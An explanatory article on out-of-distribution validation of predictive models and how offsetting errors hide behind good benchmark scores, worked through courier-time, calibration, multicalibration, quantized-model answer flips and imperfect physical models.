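# Out-of-distribution validation of AI systems and the detection of offsetting errors

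## Benchmarks, distributions and errors

Out-of-distribution validation means testing a predictive system on cases that differ in kind from those its makers used to build it. Researchers apply it to image classifiers, weather and climate models, chemistry software, game-playing programs and language models. It can uncover offsetting errors (also called compensating errors), which are two or more errors that cancel in a prediction or an average, so that the result is right although the parts behind it are wrong. A system with such errors can do very well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, but do badly once conditions change and the errors no longer cancel.

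### Models, training and tuning

A model here is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A courier firm might predict delivery times with a model that has only two parameters, the minutes per kilometre of driving and a fixed number of minutes for loading and handing over. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, most of which don't correspond to any real-world quantity that anyone can name.

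Training is an automatic search for good parameter values. A program compares the model's predictions with known answers, computes a penalty for each mismatch (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard name for this, empirical risk minimization. The courier firm would feed in its delivery records and get back the two parameter values that most closely reproduce the recorded times.

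People set hyperparameters, such as the size of a network, before training starts. The tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) allows for choosing them by intuition or using a software library's defaults. Builders of physical simulations also adjust coefficients by hand until the output resembles what instruments recorded. All of this is tuning, which means choosing parameters or settings, by training or by hand, so that outputs match a chosen set of data.

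The loss depends only on the final prediction. If the courier's model has both the driving speed and the loading time wrong but still gets the total right, the loss is zero and the search stops. Even a perfect fit describes only the training records. Carnegie Mellon University's *Evaluating Statistical Models* gives the example of a fitted slope of 4.02, which can hardly be wrong as a summary of the training data but supports no claim about other data without added assumptions.

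### The held-out test

A model with many parameters can reproduce its training data, including chance patterns, and still predict new cases poorly. The usual safeguard is to hold back some data for testing. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, described a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it, works freely on the rest, and then uses the reserved part for an unbiased assessment. Larson had already split an educational sample at random in 1931 to see how much a correlation shrank between the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop between an original sample and a check sample when predicting success in marriage.

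Machine learning researchers began splitting data into training and test sets around 1960. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers and published poor results for a recognition method developed by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe asked for the punch cards, fitted his method to 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. His error rate was about 60%, and this may have been the field's first such split.

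The split between training and evaluation data became standard partly because of funding. By the mid-1980s, funders had seen artificial intelligence research deliver less than promised, and Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, responded with shared speech datasets and regular scoring. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace today's benchmarks to that arrangement and identify four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

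The argument for the held-out test is short. Let f be the model, ℓ the loss, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) the held-out inputs with their true answers. The test yields the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

while the quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss over all the cases that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which R̂ is a valid measure of R. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; the test cases must be independent draws from that one source; and there must be enough of them. On the last condition theory supplies a rate. For a loss with fixed limits the likely gap between R̂ and R shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many test cases narrow it tenfold. Nothing in this argument depends on how the model works inside, which is why the same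 test serves for any model at all.

Independence is the condition people most easily break. University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* describes a hypothetical researcher whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, against a rival's 68%, and who then notices a setting to change. Each further attempt makes the test set a little more like tuning data. For k models fixed in advance and n test cases, the largest error among the k estimates is on the order of √(log k / n). If each new model depends on earlier scores, that error can reach the order of √(k/n). With 10,000 test cases and 1,000 models, these are about 0.03 and 0.3, ignoring constants.

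Reusing benchmarks has caused less overfitting in practice than in the worst case. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation and found that even a decade of reuse had led to little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks. They add that the evidence comes mostly from classification, and that overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where the answer is a quantity.

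### Distributions, and two ways they change

A distribution describes how often each possible case occurs. For the courier firm, it covers the distances (many trips of 5 km, few of 12) and, for each distance, the spread of times that drivers take. It is written as a joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and answers Y. Yu and colleagues treat a problem as ordinary if training and test cases come from the same P(X, Y), and as one of out-of-distribution generalization if the two distributions differ. An in-distribution test uses new cases from the same source as the training or tuning data, while an out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different source, range or combination of conditions.

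Handwritten digits have been used for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took its training digits from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high school students, so programs were tested on handwriting from a different group than the one they were trained on. When Burges, Cortes and LeCun made the MNIST benchmark from this material in 1998, they mixed the two groups and made a new split into training and test sets. This turned a mild out-of-distribution test into an in-distribution test with much the same digits, though *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts the change as a detail of the dataset's history.

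It is harder to tell whether a test lies outside a model's training distribution when the model was trained on text from much of the public internet, because evaluators often do not know what the training data contained. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats this as a threat to comparisons between models as well.

A joint distribution factors into two parts, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Either part can change. Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, so the rule that links picture to label has not changed.

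Concept shift is a change in the rule that relates inputs to correct answers. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a change in a loan's interest rate, after which a customer whose income and history are unchanged may be a different risk. Redefining a category can also cause concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that moving the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive changes the correct answer for some inputs.

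A test meant to uncover offsetting errors needs new inputs and an unchanged relation between inputs and answers. If the relation has changed, even a model that had every part right for the old conditions will fail, so the failure is no sign of a hidden fault. If only the inputs have changed, a model that had captured the relation correctly would still give good answers, so a failure points to something that was wrong or missing from the start.

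Data alone may not be enough to show that the relation is unchanged. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of a changed relation is ill-defined when training and test inputs do not cover the same range. For example, if the courier firm's records contain no trip of 20 km, they do not determine the relation at 20 km, so they cannot be used to tell whether it has changed. That requires outside knowledge, such as a physical law that holds in both ranges. A test is also not informative merely because its distribution is far from the training distribution, since no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, as Yu and colleagues stress.

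### Measures of error

Six terms are enough to describe how well a model did.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Prediction minus true value, with its plus or minus sign kept | Predicted 21 minutes, took 25: −4 |
| Absolute error | The size of the signed error, without the sign | 4 |
| Squared error | The signed error multiplied by itself | 16 |
| Accuracy | The share of cases that a classifier gets right | 90 of 100 photographs: 90% |
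| Aggregate score | One number that summarises performance over many test cases | Absolute errors of 4, 1 and 1 minutes: a mean of 2 |
| Probability calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Rain on 7 of the 10 days with a forecast of 70% |

Squared error gives large misses most of the weight. If three deliveries have errors of 4, 1 and 1 minutes, the squares are 16, 1 and 1, so the first delivery contributes 16 of the total 18. Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Of these measures, only the signed error keeps the direction of a miss, which determines whether two errors cancel or add up.

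### What a good score leaves open

Suppose that driving takes the courier 3 minutes per kilometre, and loading and handing over take another 10 minutes. A model trained on records of trips between 4 and 6 km has learned 5 minutes per kilometre and no time for loading or handing over. Both parameters are badly wrong, but the model correctly predicts 25 minutes for a 5 km trip and misses by only 2 minutes at 4 and 6 km, an error that ordinary variation in traffic would easily hide. It therefore scores well on a held-out test of trips of similar length. For a 20 km trip, it predicts 100 minutes when the true time is 70. The good score was evidence only that the net error was small on inputs like those in the test, not that either parameter was right.

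In their review, Liao and colleagues borrow the distinction between internal and external validity from evaluation theory. Internal validity concerns a single benchmark. It is damaged by wrong labels, unfair comparisons, too few test cases, or test items that also occur in the training data. In the image benchmark CIFAR-100, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and scores fell by as much as 14% in relative terms after researchers removed the duplicates. External validity concerns the step from the benchmark to anything beyond it. The review separates a learning problem, which is a particular dataset with a particular metric, from a task, which people state in words, such as "classify images". A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as a sign of progress on a task.

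The courier's held-out test can have flawless internal validity, with many fresh trips and correctly recorded times, but its external validity is weak, and more or cleaner trips of the same length would do little to improve it. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F supports a further inference I only together with additional assumptions A. To infer that each part of a model is right, one has to assume that no model with different parts would have scored as well. That assumption fails under underspecification, where many different models fit the training data and the held-out test equally well.

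The review by Liao and colleagues describes classifiers that detected collapsed lungs on X-ray images with high accuracy but failed disproportionately on new diagnoses. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifiers were detecting the tube. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance dropped by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets. This resembles offsetting error but is not a pure example, because the classifiers used a wrong cue in place of the right one and no two measured quantities cancelled. A larger held-out set from the same archive would have contained drains in about the same proportion, so the score would have stayed high.

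## What offsetting errors are and how averages hide them

The driving parameter in the courier's model was 2 minutes per kilometre too high, which added 10 minutes to the estimate for a 5 km trip. The model also left out the 10 minutes needed for loading and handing over, so the two errors cancelled out.

If the errors in a result contribute signed amounts e₁ to eₖ, the total error is E = e₁ + … + eₖ. The errors offset each other when |E| is less than |e₁| + … + |eₖ|, and they offset completely when E is zero. For a trip of d kilometres, the courier's model has a total error of E = 2d − 10 minutes. This error is zero at 5 km but +30 minutes at 20 km, where the driving error has grown to +40 minutes and the loading error is still −10.

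A practical way to recognise offsetting errors is to correct one, leave the rest alone and see whether the result gets worse. Adding the missing 10 minutes to the courier's model but keeping the wrong driving speed would worsen the prediction for a 5 km trip, moving it from 25 minutes to 35. When errors add up, as they do here, an offset always means that correcting at least one of them on its own makes the result worse.

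### Four forms

**Across cases.** Suppose a model predicts 10 minutes too many for half of all trips and 10 too few for the other half. The mean signed error is zero, the mean absolute error is 10 and the mean squared error is 100. In general,

mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the signed errors

so a mean signed error of zero puts no limit on how wrong the individual predictions are.

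Errors can offset **across parameters**, as in the courier example at 5 km. Absolute error, squared error and every other score that uses only final predictions fail to detect this, because the two mistakes cancel before the prediction's error is computed.

Errors can also offset each other across stages, since many systems pass the output of one component to the next. For example, one program might overstate distances, and the next might assume too little time per kilometre. The final score hides these errors too, but an engineer can often check the intermediate output directly, in this case by comparing the distances with a map.

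Offsetting can also occur between versions of a system, when an update breaks as many answers as it fixes. Each version's accuracy is correct, but the difference of zero between them is misleading because it hides the changes. This case stretches the definition of offsetting errors a little, since the changes cancel rather than the errors themselves.

| Form | Measure that hides it | Check that can reveal it |
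|---|---|---|
| Across cases | Mean signed error | Mean absolute or squared error; signed errors for each group |
| Across parameters | Any score of final predictions on similar inputs | Inputs that change the contributions by different amounts |
| Across stages | Any score of the final output | A separate test of each stage |
| Across versions | Difference between two aggregate scores | Comparison of the two versions case by case |

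### A perfect average from two wrong forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives every case in group A a 30% chance of some event and every case in group B a 10% chance, and the event then happens in 20% of the cases in each group. If the groups are equally large, the average forecast is 20%, which matches the observed rate because the overestimate in A cancels the underestimate in B. If 90% of the cases come from A, the average forecast rises to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%, while the observed rate is still 20%. This is a covariate shift, because the mix of groups has changed but the forecasts and true rates within each group have not. Offsetting errors can also hide in a ratio of forecast to observed events, such as the one weather researchers compute for broken records, by making it equal 1.

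Squared error does detect the fault. For a forecast p of an event with true probability q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 in both groups. A forecaster who said 20% throughout would score 0.16. The difference is small, and someone who doesn't know that 0.16 was possible can't tell whether a score of 0.17 reflects flawed forecasts or outcomes that are hard to predict. The expected squared error is also 0.17 for any mix of the two groups, so it doesn't show that the average forecast will be 8 percentage points too high where group A dominates.

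### Cancellation inside calibration bins

A common check on stated probabilities is to sort the forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with how often the forecasts in it came true. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives the formula for the usual summary, the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of cases, Bₘ is the set of cases in bin m, conf is their average stated probability and acc is the share that came true. The absolute value is taken after averaging within each bin, so errors within a bin can still cancel. If one bin runs from 0 to one third, groups A and B both fall into it, and the calibration error is zero if the groups are the same size. Bins a tenth wide would separate them and give an error of 0.10. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) has a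 similar example, in which half the forecasts in a bin are 0.35, half are 0.65 and the true rate is 0.5. The usual measure gives 0, although every forecast is off by 0.15.

Narrower bins help up to a point. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that most confidence values from image-recognition networks fell into one or two of the customary 15 bins, and that the size of the test set limits the number of usable bins, because estimates from bins with few cases are noisy. More data does not fully solve the problem, because confidence values remain unevenly spread however many cases one collects. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) examined a bin from 0.9 to 1 with an average calibration error of only 2.15%. Most of its cases lay above 0.98, where the error was small, and they outweighed a large error between 0.90 and 0.96. This is dilution; the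 paper uses a separate term, "internal compensation", for the cancelling of errors inside a bin, and attributes both to the uneven spread of confidence values.

Other refinements split the cases differently. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes a classifier whose usual calibration error is 0 but rises to 0.4 when the cases are separated by predicted class. This can happen if the classifier predicts two classes equally often, always with 60% confidence, but is right in 20% of its predictions of one class and all of its predictions of the other. *V-ECE* (2026) reports overconfidence and underconfidence as two numbers that add up to the total, so a mixture of the two becomes visible. But both numbers still compare forecasts with average outcomes for cases that received the same forecast, so errors can also cancel among those cases.

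### Multicalibration

In a reversed version of the two-group example, the forecaster gives everyone a 20% chance, but the event happens in 30% of group A and 10% of group B. Every case has the same forecast, so binning by forecast can't separate the groups. If the groups are the same size, the event happens 20% of the time overall and the calibration error is zero. If group A grows to 90% of the cases, the event happens 28% of the time, but the forecast is still 20%.

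Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, were concerned with the harm this does to people. A lender could give every member of a community that community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members would be refused. The proposed remedy is multicalibration. Take a list C of groups and a tolerance α. For each group S on the list and each forecast value v, collect the members of S who received the forecast v, and require that

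|v − average true probability among them| ≤ α

The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group. Groups may overlap and can be defined by a rule, such as a combination of four attributes. If A and B are among the groups and α is small, the forecaster who says 20% to everyone fails, and so does the one who says 30% and 10%. A forecaster who passes with α = 0 gets the average right for every mix of A and B, as long as the rates within the groups don't change.

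Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that can adjust any existing predictor to meet the demand without making it less accurate, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so errors inside an unlisted part of group A can still cancel. The groups must also be fairly large. If the smallest one makes up a share γ of the population, a simple upper bound on the number of labelled cases needed grows with log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶), so halving the smallest permitted group multiplies the bound by 64. The paper improves on this bound, but the computing time still grows in proportion to the number of groups. When the groups are defined by a rich family of rules, the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. The method also takes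 the recorded outcomes as given, so it does not correct bias in the data.

The groups must also be recognisable before the outcome is known, because choosing a group by its results can make a sound forecaster look wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains, correctly, that the forecasts for her two dry days were far too high, but nobody could have told those days from the other eight in advance.

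### Answers that flip between versions

Offsetting errors between versions of a model are easy to count in compressed language models. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Engineers want the copy to behave like the original, and they usually checked this by confirming that both had about the same accuracy on benchmarks. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the answers one by one. They applied up to six quantization schemes to each of several chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

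The table shows some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. All figures are percentages of questions, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and compressed copy | Change in accuracy | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B, 8-bit (Bitsandbytes) | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | −0.14 | 6.49 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
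| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit (Bitsandbytes) | −0.78 | 5.65 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | −2.36 | 13.62 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit weights only (GPTQ) | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The near-balance seems odd, because a right answer that changes can only become wrong, while a wrong answer that changes can move to any of three other options, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the margin averaged 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. In the 4-bit copy, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. The original got 63.17% of questions right, so the wrong answers that changed came to about 4.9% of all questions. About half of these must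 have become right to produce the 2.4% in the table, compared with the third expected by chance.

The same cancellation affects perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability the model gives to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. At the strongest setting, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model would have guessed correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. They concede that compression may not act exactly like this noise.

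Whether flips matter to users is less certain. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks judged by GPT-4, all six compressed copies of the largest Llama 2 model scored below the original's 7.43, and the 4-bit Bitsandbytes copy scored 7.02. But one copy of the 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.35 points, nearly as much as the Bitsandbytes copy lost, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the judging. They call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the eventual task.

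Later work has mostly refined the measurement. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most probable next token changed, whether or not it was correct. Where the original model was nearly undecided, the disturbance narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it (the median share was 50.4%), which is consistent with compression acting as roughly symmetric noise. The rate of change closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Total variation drops the signs of these differences before averaging, so rises and falls can't cancel as they do in perplexity.

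*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60% accuracy that is 20% to 60%, so up to 80% of the answers could flip between right and wrong with no change in the score. The paper's measurements are weaker than its proof. It subtracts a joint-correctness share of 68.2% from 100% to get a flip rate of 31.8%, which wrongly includes the questions that both models missed. The accuracy figures for that comparison, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply a flip rate of 15.4%. In the paper's example of identical accuracy, both versions scored 52% on a test with two options per question, so most of the flips are what two models guessing at random would produce.

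A flip count also needs a baseline, because the same model may answer differently after a restart. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this on two decision models. Restarting a 4-bit copy changed up to 20 decisions in one model and 22 in the other, while quantization changed 139 and 136. Noise was about a seventh of the effect, so a small flip rate from a single run may be mostly noise.

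Real updates raise average accuracy more often than they leave it unchanged, but a higher average can still hide new errors. In research on image classifiers, such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in six updates of open language models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the tasks counted, depending on the update, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Asked to identify the loudest animal on Earth, one new version chose the howler monkey, although its predecessor had correctly chosen the blue whale. The models are small by current standards,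 at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the HumanEval counts are too low for precise rates.

### Faults that resemble offsetting errors

Overfitting also makes a score better than the model deserves, but a held-out test detects it, whereas offsetting parameters pass that test.

A misleading cue, such as the chest drain, needs no second error to balance it. Teaching a classifier to use the right anatomical sign instead of the drain would improve it, whereas correcting only one of two offsetting errors can make predictions worse. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports research on such cues in which the model with the best average performance could be the worst on 6 to 75% of the data from a new setting. The researchers searched for the subsets where this happened, so the figures show that an average can hide such failures but not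 how often they usually occur.

Label noise means that some answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, so even a perfect model loses points. It differs from offsetting errors, in which the model's own errors cancel out.

A hidden weak subgroup is the easiest of these to confuse with offsetting across cases, because an average conceals both. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write the overall risk (the expected loss) as a weighted sum over groups, R = Σ π_G · R_G, where π_G is a group's share of the cases and R_G is its own risk. For the usual losses, such as the error rate, no term can be negative, so a good group can dilute a bad one but not cancel it. A group with 5% of the cases and a 40% error rate adds 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. On the intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV, a model with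 standard training had an average accuracy of 80.0%, but only 72.1% in its worst group. Signed errors, by contrast, can be negative, so two badly predicted groups with errors in opposite directions can produce an average error of zero.

### A second stage that undoes the first

Suppose the courier firm splits its driving-time model into two programs. The first turns addresses into distances and overstates every distance by 20%. The second turns distances into driving times. It was trained on the first program's output and learned 2.5 minutes per kilometre, although the true figure is 3. For a 5 km trip, the first program reports 6 km and the second predicts 15 minutes, which is the correct time. For a 20 km trip, the first reports 24 km and the second predicts 60 minutes, which is also the correct time. The final predictions will be right however far the test trips lie from the training data.

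Whether the second program contains an error depends on its job. Its figure of 2.5 minutes is wrong as the time a kilometre takes, but it exactly corrects for this particular distance program, so a firm that only ever uses the two together has nothing to fix. If someone repairs the first program, however, the pair predicts 12.5 minutes for a 5 km trip, so improving one part has made the whole worse. Engineers who expect to replace parts separately therefore have good reason to count the learned correction as an error, and they can find it only by testing the second program with true distances.

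If the first program adds a constant 1 km instead of 20%, a second program that multiplies by 2.5 is wrong even as a correction. For a 5 km trip, the first program still reports 6 km and the second still gets 15 minutes. But for a 20 km trip, the first reports 21 km and the second predicts 52.5 minutes, when the truth is 60. The second program corrects the bias only near the distances it learned from, and a test on long trips would show the error.

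Stages can also offset each other by accident, without being trained to. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, reducing one model to 8 bits flipped 51 decisions when the software running it stayed the same, but only 47 when the software changed too. The software change must have reversed some of the flips caused by the reduction to 8 bits.

Offsetting errors are harder to identify inside a neural network, because training adjusts all the layers together and nobody assigns each layer a specific task. Each later layer is in effect a second stage that has adapted to the layers before it. An investigator must decide what a layer should compute before calling its output an error. The same kind of cancellation also affects tests that switch off parts of a network.

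## Why ordinary held-out tests cannot tell offsetting parameters apart

The courier's model would do well on a held-out test of any size, even though both of its parameters are wrong. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A short formula gives the amount that any combination of parameter errors adds to the prediction error, which depends on how the inputs vary together.

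### The cost of a parameter error

Let the true relation be y = β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε, where ε is random noise that no model can predict. A fitted model has coefficients b₁ to bₖ in place of the true ones, so its parameter errors are dᵢ = bᵢ − βᵢ. Leaving the noise aside, the signed error of a prediction is d₁x₁ + … + dₖxₖ. Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

expected squared error = d′Sd = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ Sᵢⱼ

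Here d is the vector of parameter errors, and S is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Noise with variance σ² adds σ² to the total, whatever the model's coefficients are.

With two inputs, the formula becomes d₁²S₁₁ + d₂²S₂₂ + 2d₁d₂S₁₂. Only the last term can be negative. If the inputs tend to be large together and the parameter errors have opposite signs, it cancels much of the other two. The courier's model is an example. Its inputs are distance and the constant 1, and their parameter errors are +2 and −10. For trips spread evenly between 4 and 6 km, the three terms are 101.3, 100 and −200. They sum to 1.3, so the root-mean-square error is 1.2 minutes. For 20 km trips, the terms are 1,600, 100 and −800. They sum to 900, so the error is 30 minutes.

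A model can have an excellent held-out score and still have large parameter errors. The score depends only on predictions, so the parameter errors d affect it only through d′Sd. The held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so S is the same for both. In many datasets S is nearly flat in some direction, so d can be large in that direction while d′Sd stays close to zero. A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of d′Sd but does not increase it.

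### Two swapped coefficients

Suppose two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their true coefficients are 2 and 1. The fitted coefficients are 1 and 2, so d = (−1, +1). If the correlation between the inputs is ρ, then d′Sd = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ).

| Correlation of the inputs | Expected squared error | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation of the true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.99 |
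| 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| −0.99 | 3.98 | 1.99 | 1.02 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the error is about 5% of the output's normal variation, so the model looks nearly perfect. At −0.99, the error is almost twice the normal variation, and predicting the average every time would be more accurate. This happens because when x₂ is close to −x₁, the true output is close to x₁, but the model predicts a value close to −x₁.

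The prediction error depends on the direction of the parameter errors as well as their size. Coefficients of 3 and 2 are also wrong by 1 each, but both are too high. At a correlation of 0.99, this model has a root-mean-square error of 1.99, which a held-out test would immediately reveal. Coefficients of 3 and 0 give the same error as the swapped pair, 0.14, even though this model ignores the second input.

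Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data can determine its value. If the correlation were exactly 1, only the sum of the two coefficients would be identifiable, and every pair that adds up to 3 would make the same predictions. At 0.99, each coefficient is identifiable in principle, but the data determine it poorly. With 50 training cases and noise of standard deviation 1, the swapped coefficients are one standard error from the truth along the flat direction, so roughly a third of least-squares fits would be at least that far from the truth in that direction or its opposite.

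Offsetting parameter errors barely worsen the held-out scores of such fits. For a least-squares fit with k parameters and n training cases, where n is much larger than k, the average value of d′Sd is about σ²k/n whatever the correlation between the inputs. Correlated inputs make the parameter errors larger, but only in directions where those errors have little effect on predictions, and the larger size and smaller effect cancel exactly. The expected held-out score is therefore the same whether the data determine the coefficients well or badly.

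The swapped coefficients matter only to someone who plans to change one input without the other, or to use the model where the two inputs are correlated differently.

### A model of the wrong form

The swapped coefficients had a correct alternative, since coefficients of 2 and 1 would have made the model perfect. Often no choice of parameters would, because the model leaves something out. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied the smallest possible case, which they called the simple machine. Someone puts an effort x into a machine and gets out an amount of work y. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would turn effort into work without losses. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows

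y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a set of lecture slides on the same example, fits the line to observations from three ranges of x. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets.

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
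| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. In the middle range, the true value is 3 standard errors from the estimate with 11 observations and nearly 7 with 91. The value the estimates converge to also depends on the range, because friction takes a larger share of the work at higher effort. The one estimate close to 0.65, from 31 observations in the lowest range, is close by chance, since unlimited data from that range would give 0.605.

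An ordinary held-out test would barely detect the fault. The standard errors imply observation noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the root-mean-square difference between the line with β = 0.565 and the real machine is only about 0.05. The held-out error would therefore be about 0.254, compared with 0.250 for a perfect model. Outside that range, the difference between the line and the machine grows quickly.

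| Effort x | Real output | Prediction with β = 0.565 | Prediction with β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 | 6.50 |

The low value of β and the missing friction are offsetting errors, so correcting only β makes the predictions at x = 4, 6 and 10 worse. A model of the wrong form can therefore extrapolate worse with a true parameter than with a false one. Here, the true value of β gives better predictions only at efforts below about 1.4.

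*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives a similar example, fitting a model without air resistance to the first second of a ball's fall from 8 metres. The fit gives a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 m/s², although the true value in the example is 10. By the example's equations, the real ball is still 0.14 metres above the ground after 1.5 seconds, while the fitted model puts it 1.8 metres below the ground.

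#### Adding a correction term

A natural remedy is to add a flexible correction curve δ(x), which statisticians call model discrepancy, so that y = βx + δ(x) + noise. O'Hagan and Marc Kennedy had proposed this in 2001, treating δ as a smooth random curve with an average of zero. For the simple machine, the correction makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. According to O'Hagan, the plain line is not accurate even within that range, because its error there never shrinks to zero.

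The correction term doesn't recover β. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports average estimates of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. The term also doesn't fix extrapolation. With data only up to x = 4, the prediction at x = 6 is still tolerable, but more data of the same kind don't improve it, and predictions beyond 6 are worse.

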